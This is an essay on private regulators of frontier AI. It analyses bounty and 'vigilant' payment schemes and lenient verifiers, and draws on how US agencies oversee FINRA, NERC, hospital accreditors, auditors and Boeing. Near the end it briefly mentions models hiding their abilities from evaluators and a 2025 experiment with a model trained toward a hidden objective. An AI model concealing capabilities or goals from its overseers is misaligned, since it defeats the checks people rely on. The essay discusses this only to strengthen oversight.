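- A bounty rewards the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company.
- A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company.

The table gives the regulator's profit under each scheme, worked out from the paper's formulas for a payment of 1.2 units.

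| Companies' behavior | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because it stops paying when regulation works. Companies behave safely under a high-quality regulator, which then earns no bounties and stops investing in quality, so the companies go back to taking risks. A larger bounty could make quality profitable, but only while companies were reckless. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system could have the same flaw if it gave its best ratings to regulators for exposing unsafe companies. Bounties also give regulators a reason to exaggerate what they find.

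The vigilant incentive works much better. When companies adjust their behavior to the regulator, high quality pays if

P > k / (1 − q²)

where P is the payment, k is the extra cost of high quality and q is a low-quality regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. In the main example k is 1 and q is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough.

Even so, some regulators drift. If companies have become safe out of habit, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment and saves the cost of testing, as the first row of the table shows. Regulators then relax their oversight, and unsafe companies can return unnoticed. If companies are reckless whatever the regulator does, even a good regulator usually loses the payment, so it also stops trying to regulate well.

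The result depends heavily on Bova and colleagues' assumption that the government discovers every unsafe company a regulator misses and always reclaims the payment (d and c are both 100%). If the government reclaimed the payment in only one case in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10 units instead of 1. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the journal version of the model, states that the government must monitor AI incidents to reclaim payments. Such monitoring would rarely help with a kind of harm that has never occurred.

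Several other assumptions favor the market. Companies can tell a good regulator from a bad one before deciding how to behave. The model matches companies with regulators, so a strict regulator does not lose particular clients, and the only cost of quality is the fixed 1 unit. The model also leaves out collusion and regulatory capture, although Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies' rewards to a friendly regulator could outweigh anything the government offers. It includes 50 companies, far more than there are at the frontier of AI. Bova reports that reducing the number of regulators to about ten made no difference, but reducing the number of companies to about ten weakened the benefits.

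Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that regulates companies directly and is just as good at catching them. Direct regulation reduced risk more, but they preferred the market because direct regulation also slowed companies down when society would have been better off letting them take risks. They found that this overregulation stops being an important concern when AI could do enough harm to outsiders, so their argument for the market over direct regulation is weakest for catastrophic risks.

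### The race to the bottom and the licensing reply

The main objection to regulatory markets is that competition rewards the most lenient regulator. Weil argues that a developer shopping for a lenient verifier will find one, as issuers of securities did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Even if most verifiers are honest, the market can shift toward those that are not. Customers may not prevent this. People who buy electrical appliances want a reliable safety mark because a fault would usually hurt them, but much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never bought or used the model.

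Supporters reply that licensing prevents the race. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that the government's power to grant and withdraw licenses separates this system from industry self-regulation. In the *Cognitive Revolution* interview, Hadfield distinguished licensed verifiers from the rating agencies, which had no such oversight and which the government had shielded from liability. Hadfield expects licensed verifiers to compete by showing the government better ways to reduce risk.

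A license does change a private regulator's incentives, but the examples given for this are weaker than they look. Hadfield and Freedman cite FINRA as a successful partnership between a private regulator and government, yet the SEC could hardly close FINRA, so the threat of revocation cannot explain much of its good behavior. The FRONTIER Act would also give verifiers an immunity much like the rating agencies', so preventing drift would depend almost entirely on government oversight.

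Weil doubts that the government can spot a lenient verifier, because doing so takes enough expertise to second-guess the verifier's technical judgments, and a government with that expertise would have much less reason to outsource the work. This is a serious concern about how skilled an agency's staff must be, but less so about how many it needs. An agency that thoroughly rechecked one assessment in ten and recognized leniency 40% of the time would reach the 4% detection rate in the earlier example. For the verifier with four clients, the agency would need to recheck half of all assessments, recognize leniency half the time, and revoke the license in every case it found. Rechecking half of the assessments seems feasible with only a handful of frontier developers. Recognizing leniency half the time may be harder, since the agency would need people about as skilled as the verifier's own.

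The reply therefore holds only if d comes mainly from the agency's own checks before any harm occurs, and d × c is at least g divided by V. Verifiers must also believe that the agency will act. Hadfield and Clark say the threat of losing a license has to be "realistic", but they admit their model cannot make up for a lack of political will to regulate the technology industry.

The easy switching they recommend raises c, because the agency can close a verifier without leaving its clients without one. But it also raises g, because a developer can more easily leave a strict verifier. An agency could reduce this conflict by letting developers switch freely when their verifier loses its license and requiring them to justify any other switch.

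## Approving, rejecting and rewriting its rules

A private regulator can be lenient by writing weak rules and enforcing them faithfully. An agency that reviews only enforcement would miss this, but one that must approve the rules can catch the weakness before it affects anyone, without visiting any firms. This power differs among US agencies. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. FERC can only send NERC's standards back or order new ones. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures exchanges, lets most of their rules take effect unless it objects.

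### Filing a rule with the SEC

Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act (U.S. Code, *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*) requires FINRA and the stock exchanges to file every proposed rule change with the SEC. The filing contains the text of the change and a short statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC then publishes the proposal and takes comments, usually for 21 days according to the SEC's *3235-0045 Supporting Statement* (2025).

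The SEC cannot gain time by publishing late. If an SRO posts its proposal on its own website, the SEC has 15 days to send the notice to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If it misses that deadline, the date of the website posting counts as the publication date.

All the later deadlines run from that date. Suppose the SEC publishes a FINRA proposal on June 1:

- Before July 1, the SEC cannot approve the proposal unless it finds good cause to move faster and publishes its reasons.
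- By July 16, after 45 days, it must approve the proposal, disapprove it, or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it. It can extend this deadline to August 30, or 90 days, if it explains why or FINRA consents.
- If it opens proceedings, it must tell FINRA which grounds for disapproval it is considering, offer a hearing, and decide by November 28, after 180 days. A second extension can take the decision to January 27, or 240 days after publication.

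If the SEC misses the deadline for its first or final decision, the rule counts as approved. This protects FINRA from SEC indecision, but an overstretched SEC may also approve rules that its staff have not properly examined. The danger is greatest with complicated proposals because they take longest to understand.

The SEC must approve a proposal that it finds consistent with the securities laws and its own regulations, and must disapprove any other. It can't reject a lawful rule merely because it prefers a different one.

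Some changes take effect on the day the SRO files them, including new fees, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative changes. The SEC can suspend such a change without a hearing within 60 days of the filing, but it must then open proceedings on whether to approve the change. A suspension is not retroactive, so a fee suspended on day 50 would still have been valid until then. Including fees seems a little odd, since a self-serving private regulator might well start by overcharging.

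Section 19(b) covers only changes that an SRO proposes. Under section 19(c), the SEC can itself add to or delete from an SRO's rules to ensure that the SRO is run fairly, to bring its rules into line with the law, or to otherwise further the law's purposes. It must publish the exact text and its reasons, let people argue against the change in writing and in person, and justify the result. The new text becomes part of the SRO's rules rather than an SEC regulation, so FINRA would have to enforce it like any other FINRA rule. The power probably has some effect even when unused, because FINRA has a reason to propose a change that the SEC could otherwise impose.

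### FERC can give orders but cannot write the text

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o*, gives FERC less control over wording. FERC can approve a NERC reliability standard that it finds reasonable, fair and in the public interest. If FERC disapproves any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC. The section sets no deadline for FERC's decision, and no standard takes effect until FERC approves it.

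FERC must also give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of a standard, but it owes NERC no deference on how a standard would affect competition. Engineers have no special knowledge of that subject, and their employers may have an interest in it.

FERC's strongest power is to order NERC to submit a new or modified standard on "a specific matter". FERC may not rewrite standards itself, but the law article *When should the FERC defer to the NERC* points out that the more exactly FERC describes what it wants, the closer it comes to writing the standard. The law gives FERC more freedom over NERC's internal rules, such as those on which companies must register with NERC, and lets it propose changes to them on its own initiative.

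### The Metcalf attack and the 90-day order

In 2013, an attacker with a rifle disabled a critical high-voltage substation in Metcalf, California. NERC's standards at the time did not specifically require utilities to protect their equipment against physical attack. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* reports that members of Congress pressed FERC to act.

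On March 7, 2014, FERC ordered NERC to submit a standard within 90 days. According to FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), the standard had to require grid owners and operators to identify their critical facilities, assess the threats to them, and carry out a plan to protect them. Someone other than the owner would have to check each step. FERC left NERC to decide which kinds of facility the standard would cover and who would do the checking.

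NERC shortened its usual comment and voting periods to meet the deadline. It also saved time by borrowing the criteria for covered facilities from one of its cybersecurity standards. It filed the new standard 77 days after the order, on May 23. Under the standard, an unaffiliated third party reviews the owner's risk assessment and security plan, and the owner must either follow the reviewer's recommendations or document why not. The FRONTIER Act would treat verifiers' recommendations to AI developers in much the same way.

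FERC then took 181 days to approve the standard, more than twice as long as NERC had taken to produce it. It published a proposed decision in July, received 33 sets of comments, and approved the standard on November 20. Utilities did not have to start complying until October 1, 2015, almost 19 months after the original order.

FERC objected to the word "widespread" in the standard, which told owners to identify substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability". NERC had not defined the word, so a utility could have read it narrowly and left important substations off its list, and FERC would have had trouble proving it wrong. The SEC could have deleted such a word from a FINRA rule itself under section 19(c), but FERC had to order NERC to remove the word or find another solution within six months of the approval order taking effect. NERC did not oppose the change, but it wanted to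 use its own procedures and to be free to propose different wording. FERC approved a version without the word on July 14, 2015, nearly eight months after approving the first version.

In this episode, the order power worked about as well as anyone could expect. FERC identified a gap and within 11 weeks had a draft from people who understood substations. The slow parts were FERC's own review and correcting a detail that FERC could not fix on its own.

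### Data centers in 2026

FERC used the same power to deal with data centers. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on July 16, ordered NERC to submit one or more standards by December 31 for computational loads, meaning the power demand of servers and other information technology. NERC had documented several disturbances in which such loads caused or contributed to grid instability.

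NERC had started work in March, before FERC issued the order, and had already told FERC that it intended to file by the end of the year, so the order did not set the agenda as the Metcalf order had. FERC praised this work but wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable gave, so it made NERC's target a legal deadline. It also told NERC to revise its registration rules, since a standard for data centers would achieve little if their operators did not have to register. A plan for further standards is due by March 1, 2027, and FERC accepted that the plan would be incomplete because the problem was still changing.

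By mid-October the proposed standards had passed NERC's final ballot. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to computational loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. According to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November. That was at least a month early, though about eight months after NERC had begun.

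FERC has seldom ordered a standard on an entirely new subject. Soon after the Metcalf case, the trade magazine POWER counted only one other such order in recent years, on geomagnetic disturbances, in which solar activity disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and can affect the grid. When a standard already exists but has faults, FERC can approve it and order changes at the same time. It did this with the word "widespread", and again in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP–012–2 and Directing Modification* (2024).

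This is usually more attractive than a remand, because a remanded standard has no force and utilities would keep following the old standard or, as after Metcalf, none at all. A low remand rate would therefore be weak evidence that FERC was satisfied with NERC's work. A low rejection rate at the SEC would also be weak evidence of satisfaction, since an SRO that learns of an objection can change or drop its proposal before the SEC has to reject it.

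### The FTC and horse racing

When Congress created HISA in 2020, it let the FTC approve or disapprove the racing regulator's rules but gave it little power to change them. The U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission oversight* contains both the original and current text. At first, the FTC could write its own rules only as interim measures, and only when necessary to protect the horses' health and safety or the integrity of races and betting. In December 2022, after a federal appeals court had held the original law unconstitutional, Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules. The new wording closely follows section 19(c).

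The FTC has 60 days from publication to decide on a proposed rule. The law requires the FTC's approval, so a rule does not take effect if the agency misses the deadline. If the FTC disapproves a rule, it has 30 days to recommend changes, and HISA can then resubmit the rule with those changes. This procedure is faster than the SEC's and guards better against neglect, though a slow agency could leave the industry waiting for rules it needs.

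The FTC approved HISA's racetrack safety rule in March 2022 (*Order Approving the Racetrack Safety Rule*, 2022). It later disapproved HISA's anti-doping rule, citing the legal uncertainty that followed the appeals court's ruling. A count of rejections would include this case, although the FTC's stated reason had nothing to do with whether the rule was too weak or too strict.

### Self-certification at the CFTC

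The CFTC relies much more on the private regulator's word. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Self-certification of rules*, a futures exchange that wants to change a rule certifies that the new version complies with the law, posts it on its website, and sends it to the CFTC at least 10 business days before using it. The exchange must explain what the rule does and describe any substantive opposing views from its board, members or market participants that it did not accept. Describing these views takes little effort and points the agency's staff to possible problems.

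The CFTC can stay the change for a further 90 days if it raises novel or complex issues, comes with an inadequate explanation, or may conflict with the law. The CFTC must take public comments for 30 days of that period. After the 90 days, the rule takes effect unless the CFTC objects that it actually conflicts with the law. If the CFTC objects, the exchange can revise the rule and try again, but the objection counts as evidence that the exchange could not truthfully certify the same rule a second time.

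In an emergency, an exchange may act first and notify the CFTC within 24 hours. It can report trivial changes, such as corrections of typing errors, in a weekly summary. The CFTC can stay a rule that is already in force while it pursues the exchange for a false certification.

The table compares the four procedures.

| Agency and private regulator | Time to decide | If the agency does nothing | Power to change the text |
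|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and FINRA | 45 days from publication, up to 240 | The rule takes effect | Can add to or delete from existing rules |
| FERC and NERC | No deadline in section 215 | The standard does not take effect | Can order a new or modified standard but not write it |
| FTC and HISA | 60 days from publication | The rule does not take effect | Can add to, delete or modify rules since December 2022 |
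| CFTC and futures exchanges | 10 business days, plus 90 days after a stay | The rule takes effect | Can begin separate proceedings to alter a rule |

### Tests that age within months

An AI verifier has few rules of the kind FINRA writes. Its most important choices are how to test a model and what score counts as a failure. These choices can go out of date quickly. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is of little use once every model passes the easy parts or developers have trained their models on the questions.

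In 2026, the leading developers have released new frontier models every few months. To see what the legal time limits would mean at that pace, suppose a verifier has four clients that each release a model every 90 days, at evenly spaced times. The verifier would then have a new model to assess about every 22 days. If it must wait for permission to use a better test, it will assess any models released in the meantime with the old one.

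| Procedure | Wait in days | Models assessed with the old test |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC, no stay | About 14 | 0 or 1 |
| SEC, decision by the first deadline | 45 | 2 |
| FTC, decision by the deadline | 60 | 2 or 3 |
| SEC, first deadline extended | 90 | 4 |
| CFTC, with the longest stay | About 104 | 4 or 5 |
| SEC, longest proceedings | 240 | 10 or 11 |
| FERC, from the Metcalf order to approval | 258 | 11 or 12 |

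The last row includes the time NERC spent writing the standard, while the other rows start when the proposal is ready. Even so, a parent agency that copied the SEC's procedure could clear almost a dozen models under an outdated test. The SEC's ordinary 45 days would be tolerable, but agencies tend to need their extensions for unfamiliar proposals, and a test for a new model ability will nearly always be unfamiliar.

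Requiring approval in advance stops a verifier from quietly making its tests easier. Suppose it fails any model that helps a novice complete 20% of the steps toward a weapon, and it wants to raise the limit to 40%. The agency would see the change before it took effect and could ask why. If the verifier only had to give notice, it might pass two dangerous models before anyone at the agency read the filing.

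Under the SEC's law, the timing of a rule change depends on its subject. Fee changes take effect at once, and most others have to wait. For AI tests, it would make more sense for the timing to depend on whether the change makes the rules stricter or looser. A verifier could add a test or lower a limit as soon as it had notified the agency, but would need approval to drop a test or raise a limit. If the agency failed to decide in time, the stricter version would stay in force, whereas under the SEC's procedure a looser standard can take effect by default.

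It will not always be obvious whether a change makes the rules stricter or weaker. A verifier might replace an old test with one that looks harder but that its clients' models happen to pass. The agency could require the verifier to run both tests for a while and report both sets of results. This would cost more, but the agency could compare the results without first judging which test was better designed. A verifier might also add expensive tests of little value, but the agency would probably learn of these soon from developers' complaints.

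Letting a private regulator change its rules by giving notice, while the agency keeps the power to suspend them, has two weaknesses that can be seen in the financial regulators' rules. First, 10 business days is too short to evaluate a serious test of dangerous abilities. Agency staff could still screen the filing in that time, and it would help if they could stay a change on the CFTC's grounds, which include an inadequate explanation. Judging an explanation takes much less expertise than judging a test. Second, an SEC suspension leaves everything done under the suspended rule intact. A similar provision for AI would leave a model's favorable finding in place even if it came from a worthless test, so an AI agency should pair any suspension with an order to reassess the affected models. The FRONTIER Act would allow such orders, but it has no procedure for amending a verifier's approved plan.

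The SEC, the FTC and the CFTC all publish proposed rules so that outsiders can find faults in them. If a verifier published its test questions, however, developers could train their models to answer them, and some questions might be dangerous in themselves. FERC faced a similar problem after the attack on the Metcalf substation, because a list of critical substations would be useful to an attacker. It required a procedure that kept sensitive information confidential but let FERC and NERC inspect it. A verifier could likewise publish what a test measures and what score counts as failure, and show the questions only to the agency. Outside researchers would then have less to criticize, so the agency would have to rely more on its own experts.

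Approval and notice requirements apply only when a verifier proposes a change, so they don't help when a verifier never updates its tests and they become outdated. FERC's power to order a standard on a named subject is most useful in this situation. An AI agency with that power could require verifiers to test, by a certain date, whether models can hide their abilities from an evaluator, and let the verifiers work out how. The agency would need to know enough to notice that the test was missing, but not enough to design it.

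FERC gives its orders to a single body. With competing verifiers, the agency would have to give the order to all of them at once, because if only one had to run a demanding new test, it could lose clients to the others. Each verifier might design a different test. That would be useful for a while, because the agency could see which test found the most problems and then require the other verifiers to match it.

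The deadline would also have to be much shorter than FERC's. NERC needed 77 days after Metcalf, even with shortened ballots, but a verifier should be faster because it has no members to consult. The agency would have to be faster too. It could let verifiers start using an ordered test on the day they submitted it and review the details afterward. FERC in effect did this when it approved the security standard and argued about the word "widespread" later.

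If the verifiers proposed a weak test, an agency with only FERC's powers could send it back, but it would then have to wait for another, and perhaps send that back too, while developers kept releasing new models. It would be better if the agency could impose its own minimum test in the meantime, as the SEC can impose a rule on FINRA. Even a crude test would do, provided it was ready when the deadline passed.

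## Inspecting how well it enforces

A private regulator can have excellent tests and still run them carelessly, so the parent agency has to look at the work itself. The agency can read the private regulator's files or re-inspect some of the firms. Where firms pay private checkers, it can review a sample of those checks.

### What files can reveal

When SEC staff inspect FINRA, they read its procedures and case files and interview its employees. They can see whether FINRA ignored a complaint, took years over a simple case or went easy on a large firm. They can also see where FINRA has no procedure. In 2012, for example, the GAO noted that FINRA had no regular process for checking whether its existing rules worked, and FINRA later set one up.

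It is hard to tell from an examiner's files what the examiner overlooked. Robbi Jones's false accounts were discovered because a FINRA examiner asked for proof of the certificate's balance. If the examiner had trusted the firm's books, the file would have shown a brokerage with enough capital, and an SEC inspector would have had little reason to doubt it.

Employees can also tamper with files. In 2011 the SEC found that the director of FINRA's Kansas City office had altered the minutes of three staff meetings hours before SEC inspectors received them. It was the third time in eight years that an employee of FINRA or its predecessor had given the SEC altered or misleading documents.

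The GAO's reviews, which take place every three years, are one step further from the brokers. They mostly test whether the SEC plans and carries out its inspections properly, so if FINRA and the SEC had both missed a fraud, the GAO would probably miss it too.

FERC's regulations require NERC to submit an assessment of its own performance every five years, most recently in 2024. FERC then decides whether NERC still qualifies for its role and can order improvements. A self-assessment is unlikely to reveal failures that NERC has not noticed, but FERC has other sources. It published an audit of NERC's budget and spending in 2012, and its staff regularly review a sample of the minor violations that NERC's regional bodies have closed without a penalty. Since 2016 FERC has also led cybersecurity audits of some utilities, which lets it directly examine firms that NERC regulates.

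### Medicare's second look at hospitals

US hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, will pay them. Most show that they meet the conditions by passing a private accreditor's inspection, usually the Joint Commission's. For decades, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) tested the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of the same hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection. The state inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found.

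GAO's *Medicare* (2004) examined inspection results for 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. State inspectors found serious deficiencies, such as inadequate nursing or poor fire safety, in 157 of them. The Joint Commission had missed the problems in 123 of these (78%). Serious deficiencies were still fairly rare, since the hospitals failed only 2% of the roughly 11,000 requirements that state inspectors checked.

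CMS's own measure, the "rate of disparity," made the Joint Commission look much better. It divides the number of hospitals where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency by the number of hospitals in the sample, including those with no serious deficiencies. In the GAO's sample, that gives 123 out of 500, or about 25%. The rate also falls when hospitals improve, even if the accreditor doesn't. If only 50 of the 500 hospitals had serious deficiencies and the Joint Commission missed all of them, the rate would be just 10%.

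The GAO recommended changing the measure, and CMS agreed. Yet the same formula appears in CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), which contains the latest published rates:

- In fiscal year 2019, state inspectors visited 99 hospitals and found serious deficiencies in 48. Accreditors had missed at least one of these deficiencies in 42 hospitals, a disparity rate of 42%.
- In fiscal year 2020, they visited 40 hospitals and found serious deficiencies in 19. Accreditors had missed at least one in 18 hospitals, a rate of 45%.

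The 2020 figures stop on March 4, when CMS suspended the visits because of COVID-19, and there are none for 2021. Accreditors failed at 88% and 95% of the hospitals that had serious deficiencies. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the GAO's 78%, because CMS counts an accreditor as having failed if it missed one serious deficiency, even if it caught four others.

The sample was also small, covering about 3% of accredited hospitals in 2019. In 2004 the GAO criticized CMS for cutting it from 5% to about 1%, and recommended restoring it to at least 5%. Small samples make it hard to compare accreditors. DNV, a competitor of the Joint Commission, had a disparity rate of 67% in 2020, but that was based on nine hospitals.

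### Why two inspections may disagree

When two inspections disagree, the earlier one may have been careless, or the hospital may have changed in the meantime. CMS assumes that a serious deficiency found on the second visit was already there on the first, but its staff check whether this is reasonable in each case and hear the accreditor's objections. For example, a nursing shortage can develop within sixty days, but a building probably wouldn't lose its fire barriers in that time.

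The two inspectors may also apply different standards or weigh the same ones differently. In 2020 the Joint Commission's disparity rate was 35% for buildings and fire safety but only 8% for other health and safety conditions. Its inspectors seem to have been much closer to the government's on patient care than the overall rate of 38% suggests.

Finally, the government's inspectors may be wrong. State inspectors sometimes did not report problems that the Joint Commission had found, either because the hospital had fixed them or because the inspectors had missed them. The disparity rate does not count these cases, so it measures the accreditor's errors as if the state inspectors had made none.

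Accreditors and hospitals pressed these objections when CMS proposed new rules, and CMS largely gave in. *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) drops the second inspection starting in June 2027. Instead, government observers will accompany the accreditor's inspectors and count how many of Medicare's conditions they properly check. An accreditor that properly checks 75 of 100 conditions will have a "process disparity rate" of 25%. If it checks too few, it will have to send CMS a plan to improve, and CMS will publish the plan after approving it.

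Direct observation removes the problem of different dates, and it shows why an accreditor misses things. In a pilot of 30 inspections, observers saw some accreditors stick to rigid timetables even when a problem needed more investigation. Some may also have taken a hospital's word that it complied instead of looking for evidence. But observation can introduce new errors. One accreditor complained that observers marked it down for not using the observers' own preferred methods.

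The larger weakness is that inspectors know someone is watching. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams. It reports that this did not happen in the pilot, but an ordinary team can also take more care in front of an observer. The GAO made the same point in 2004 about the Joint Commission's test of a new inspection process, in which observers accompanied every inspector. In the pilot, CMS told accreditors in advance that observers were coming. The new rule requires unannounced visits, although CMS says it may not always enforce this. Surprise visits would make it harder for an accreditor to send its best team, but CMS would still not learn how often an unobserved inspection misses something serious.

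### Reviewing a sample of audits

The PCAOB's inspectors read the auditor's working papers and question the audit team to decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They do not redo the audit. Each year the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors pick audits mostly by risk and some at random. In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms, most often looking at how they had checked revenue.

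The main result is the share of reviewed audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported that 46% of the audits it reviewed were deficient in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates probably overstate how common poor work is, because inspectors look for risky audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own body, notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. That is some comfort to investors, but an auditor who signs without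 evidence has still failed to do the job, even if the accounts turn out to be right.

The fall from 20% to 8% could mean that audits improved or that inspectors became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that leniency is a serious possibility. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the odds that chance alone would produce the drop were about one in 14,000. The SEC had also cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced most of its board. Audit firms have 30 days to contest a draft of each report, so they may have persuaded the new board to remove some findings. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps the drafts confidential.

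Some evidence suggests that the improvement is real. The rate was already falling in 2024, and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reported further progress in 2025, before the new members joined the board. The PCAOB has also continued to criticize other auditors. It found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). This evidence doesn't rule out special treatment for the largest firms.

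The SEC could settle the question by giving this year's inspectors some audit files from 2023 with the original findings removed. If they found far fewer deficiencies than the original inspectors did, inspections would have become more lenient. An AI agency should occasionally do the same with old assessments, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a fall in deficiencies means that the industry is safer or that inspectors are more lenient.

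### How the FAA lost sight of Boeing's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new designs on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role. Boeing paid them, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known.

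In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but none told the agency. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in that role reported undue pressure.

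Reading Boeing's submissions more carefully might not have helped the FAA, because they did not include the most important test result. The FAA could have found the problem by putting its own pilots in a simulator and making the sensor fail. Such a test would have been worthwhile for any new system that could move the aircraft's controls by itself.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the employees a large manufacturer chooses to represent the FAA, and to assign them FAA advisers. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work and must disclose safety-critical information. Before the FAA delegates the review of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

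These reforms dealt mainly with design, and the next failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that hold it in place. That June, FAA administrator Mike Whitaker told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. By then the FAA had sent more inspectors into the factories.

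The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. It had taken over issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAXs in 2019 and new 787s in 2022. In May 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its general authority to certify on the FAA's behalf, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA can therefore compare the faults each side finds. If its own inspectors find many more than Boeing's employees do, Boeing is probably missing some.

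### What a repeat AI assessment needs

To repeat an AI assessment, the government needs access to the same model. Developers change their models often, but they can save an exact copy of the version the verifier tested, along with its safeguards and settings. The government can then test the same system at a later date, which isn't possible with a hospital. The testers may also need to look inside the model. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

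The tests must also be repeatable, but a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a verifier correctly reports that a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts. If the government makes 100 attempts of its own, there is still a 13% chance that it will see no dangerous answers. The verifier therefore has to record its questions, tools, settings and number of attempts, and the government has to make enough attempts to allow for chance.

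The government should first rerun the verifier's test and then run one of its own, because repeating a test exactly will not show whether it was a good test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. If the rerun gives a different result, the verifier may have run the test badly or misreported the result. If only the government's own test finds a problem, the verifier's method may be too weak. Designing that test will take more skilled staff than rerunning the verifier's.

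The FRONTIER Act provides part of this. The Under Secretary can read a verifier's unredacted reports and supporting materials, much as the PCAOB reads an auditor's working papers. The power to order an extra assessment "to reproduce or validate" findings goes further, since a licensed verifier doing it would have access to the developer's systems and staff. The government may also have to do some technical work of its own in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce has published relevant methods, the Secretary must apply them before finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

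A second private verifier can do a useful repeat assessment, but it has its own interests. It might exaggerate a competitor's mistakes to win the client. If the market has only two or three verifiers, it might instead be lenient because the competitor will soon check its work. A developer that chose the second verifier could also pick a lenient one. Regulations under the bill could reduce these risks by letting the Under Secretary choose the second verifier, conceal the first one's results and select assessments at random, as the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors did. The government would still need to repeat a few assessments itself, or it would have no independent check on the verifiers' opinions of one another.

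### How many repeat assessments are enough

Suppose one in three models has a serious problem when the verifier assesses it, and the verifier misses 30% of these problems. If government testers find every problem, each repeat assessment has a 10% chance of exposing a miss. The chance that *n* repeats expose no misses is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 29. If the testers recognize only half of the problems the verifier missed, they need 59 repeats to get below 5%.

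One miss does not show that a verifier is bad, because even a good one might miss 10% of serious problems. To distinguish good verifiers from bad ones, the agency could wait until it has found 25 serious problems and step in if the verifier missed six or more. It would then catch a verifier that misses 30% about 81% of the time, and wrongly accuse one that misses 10% about 3% of the time. But if only one model in three has a serious problem, finding 25 would take about 75 repeat assessments, even if the government's testers missed nothing.

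A verifier with four clients that each release a model every 90 days does about 16 assessments a year. Even if the agency repeated every one, it would need almost two years to repeat 29 assessments and more than four and a half years to repeat 75. Medicare could draw on thousands of hospitals. In frontier AI, an agency that waits for evidence of a verifier's miss rate to accumulate naturally will be judging methods the verifier stopped using long ago.

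The agency can speed this up by planting the problems itself. It could prepare several models with 25 known weaknesses between them, give them to each verifier, and count how many each one finds. US medical laboratories already must pass a similar test by analyzing samples whose contents the sender knows. This would take weeks instead of years, and the results would not depend on whether the agency's own testers had missed something. A verifier might recognize the test and try harder, so the agency should disguise the models as ordinary work where it can. It should also vary the weaknesses, because a verifier with one bad method could miss ten similar ones for the same reason.

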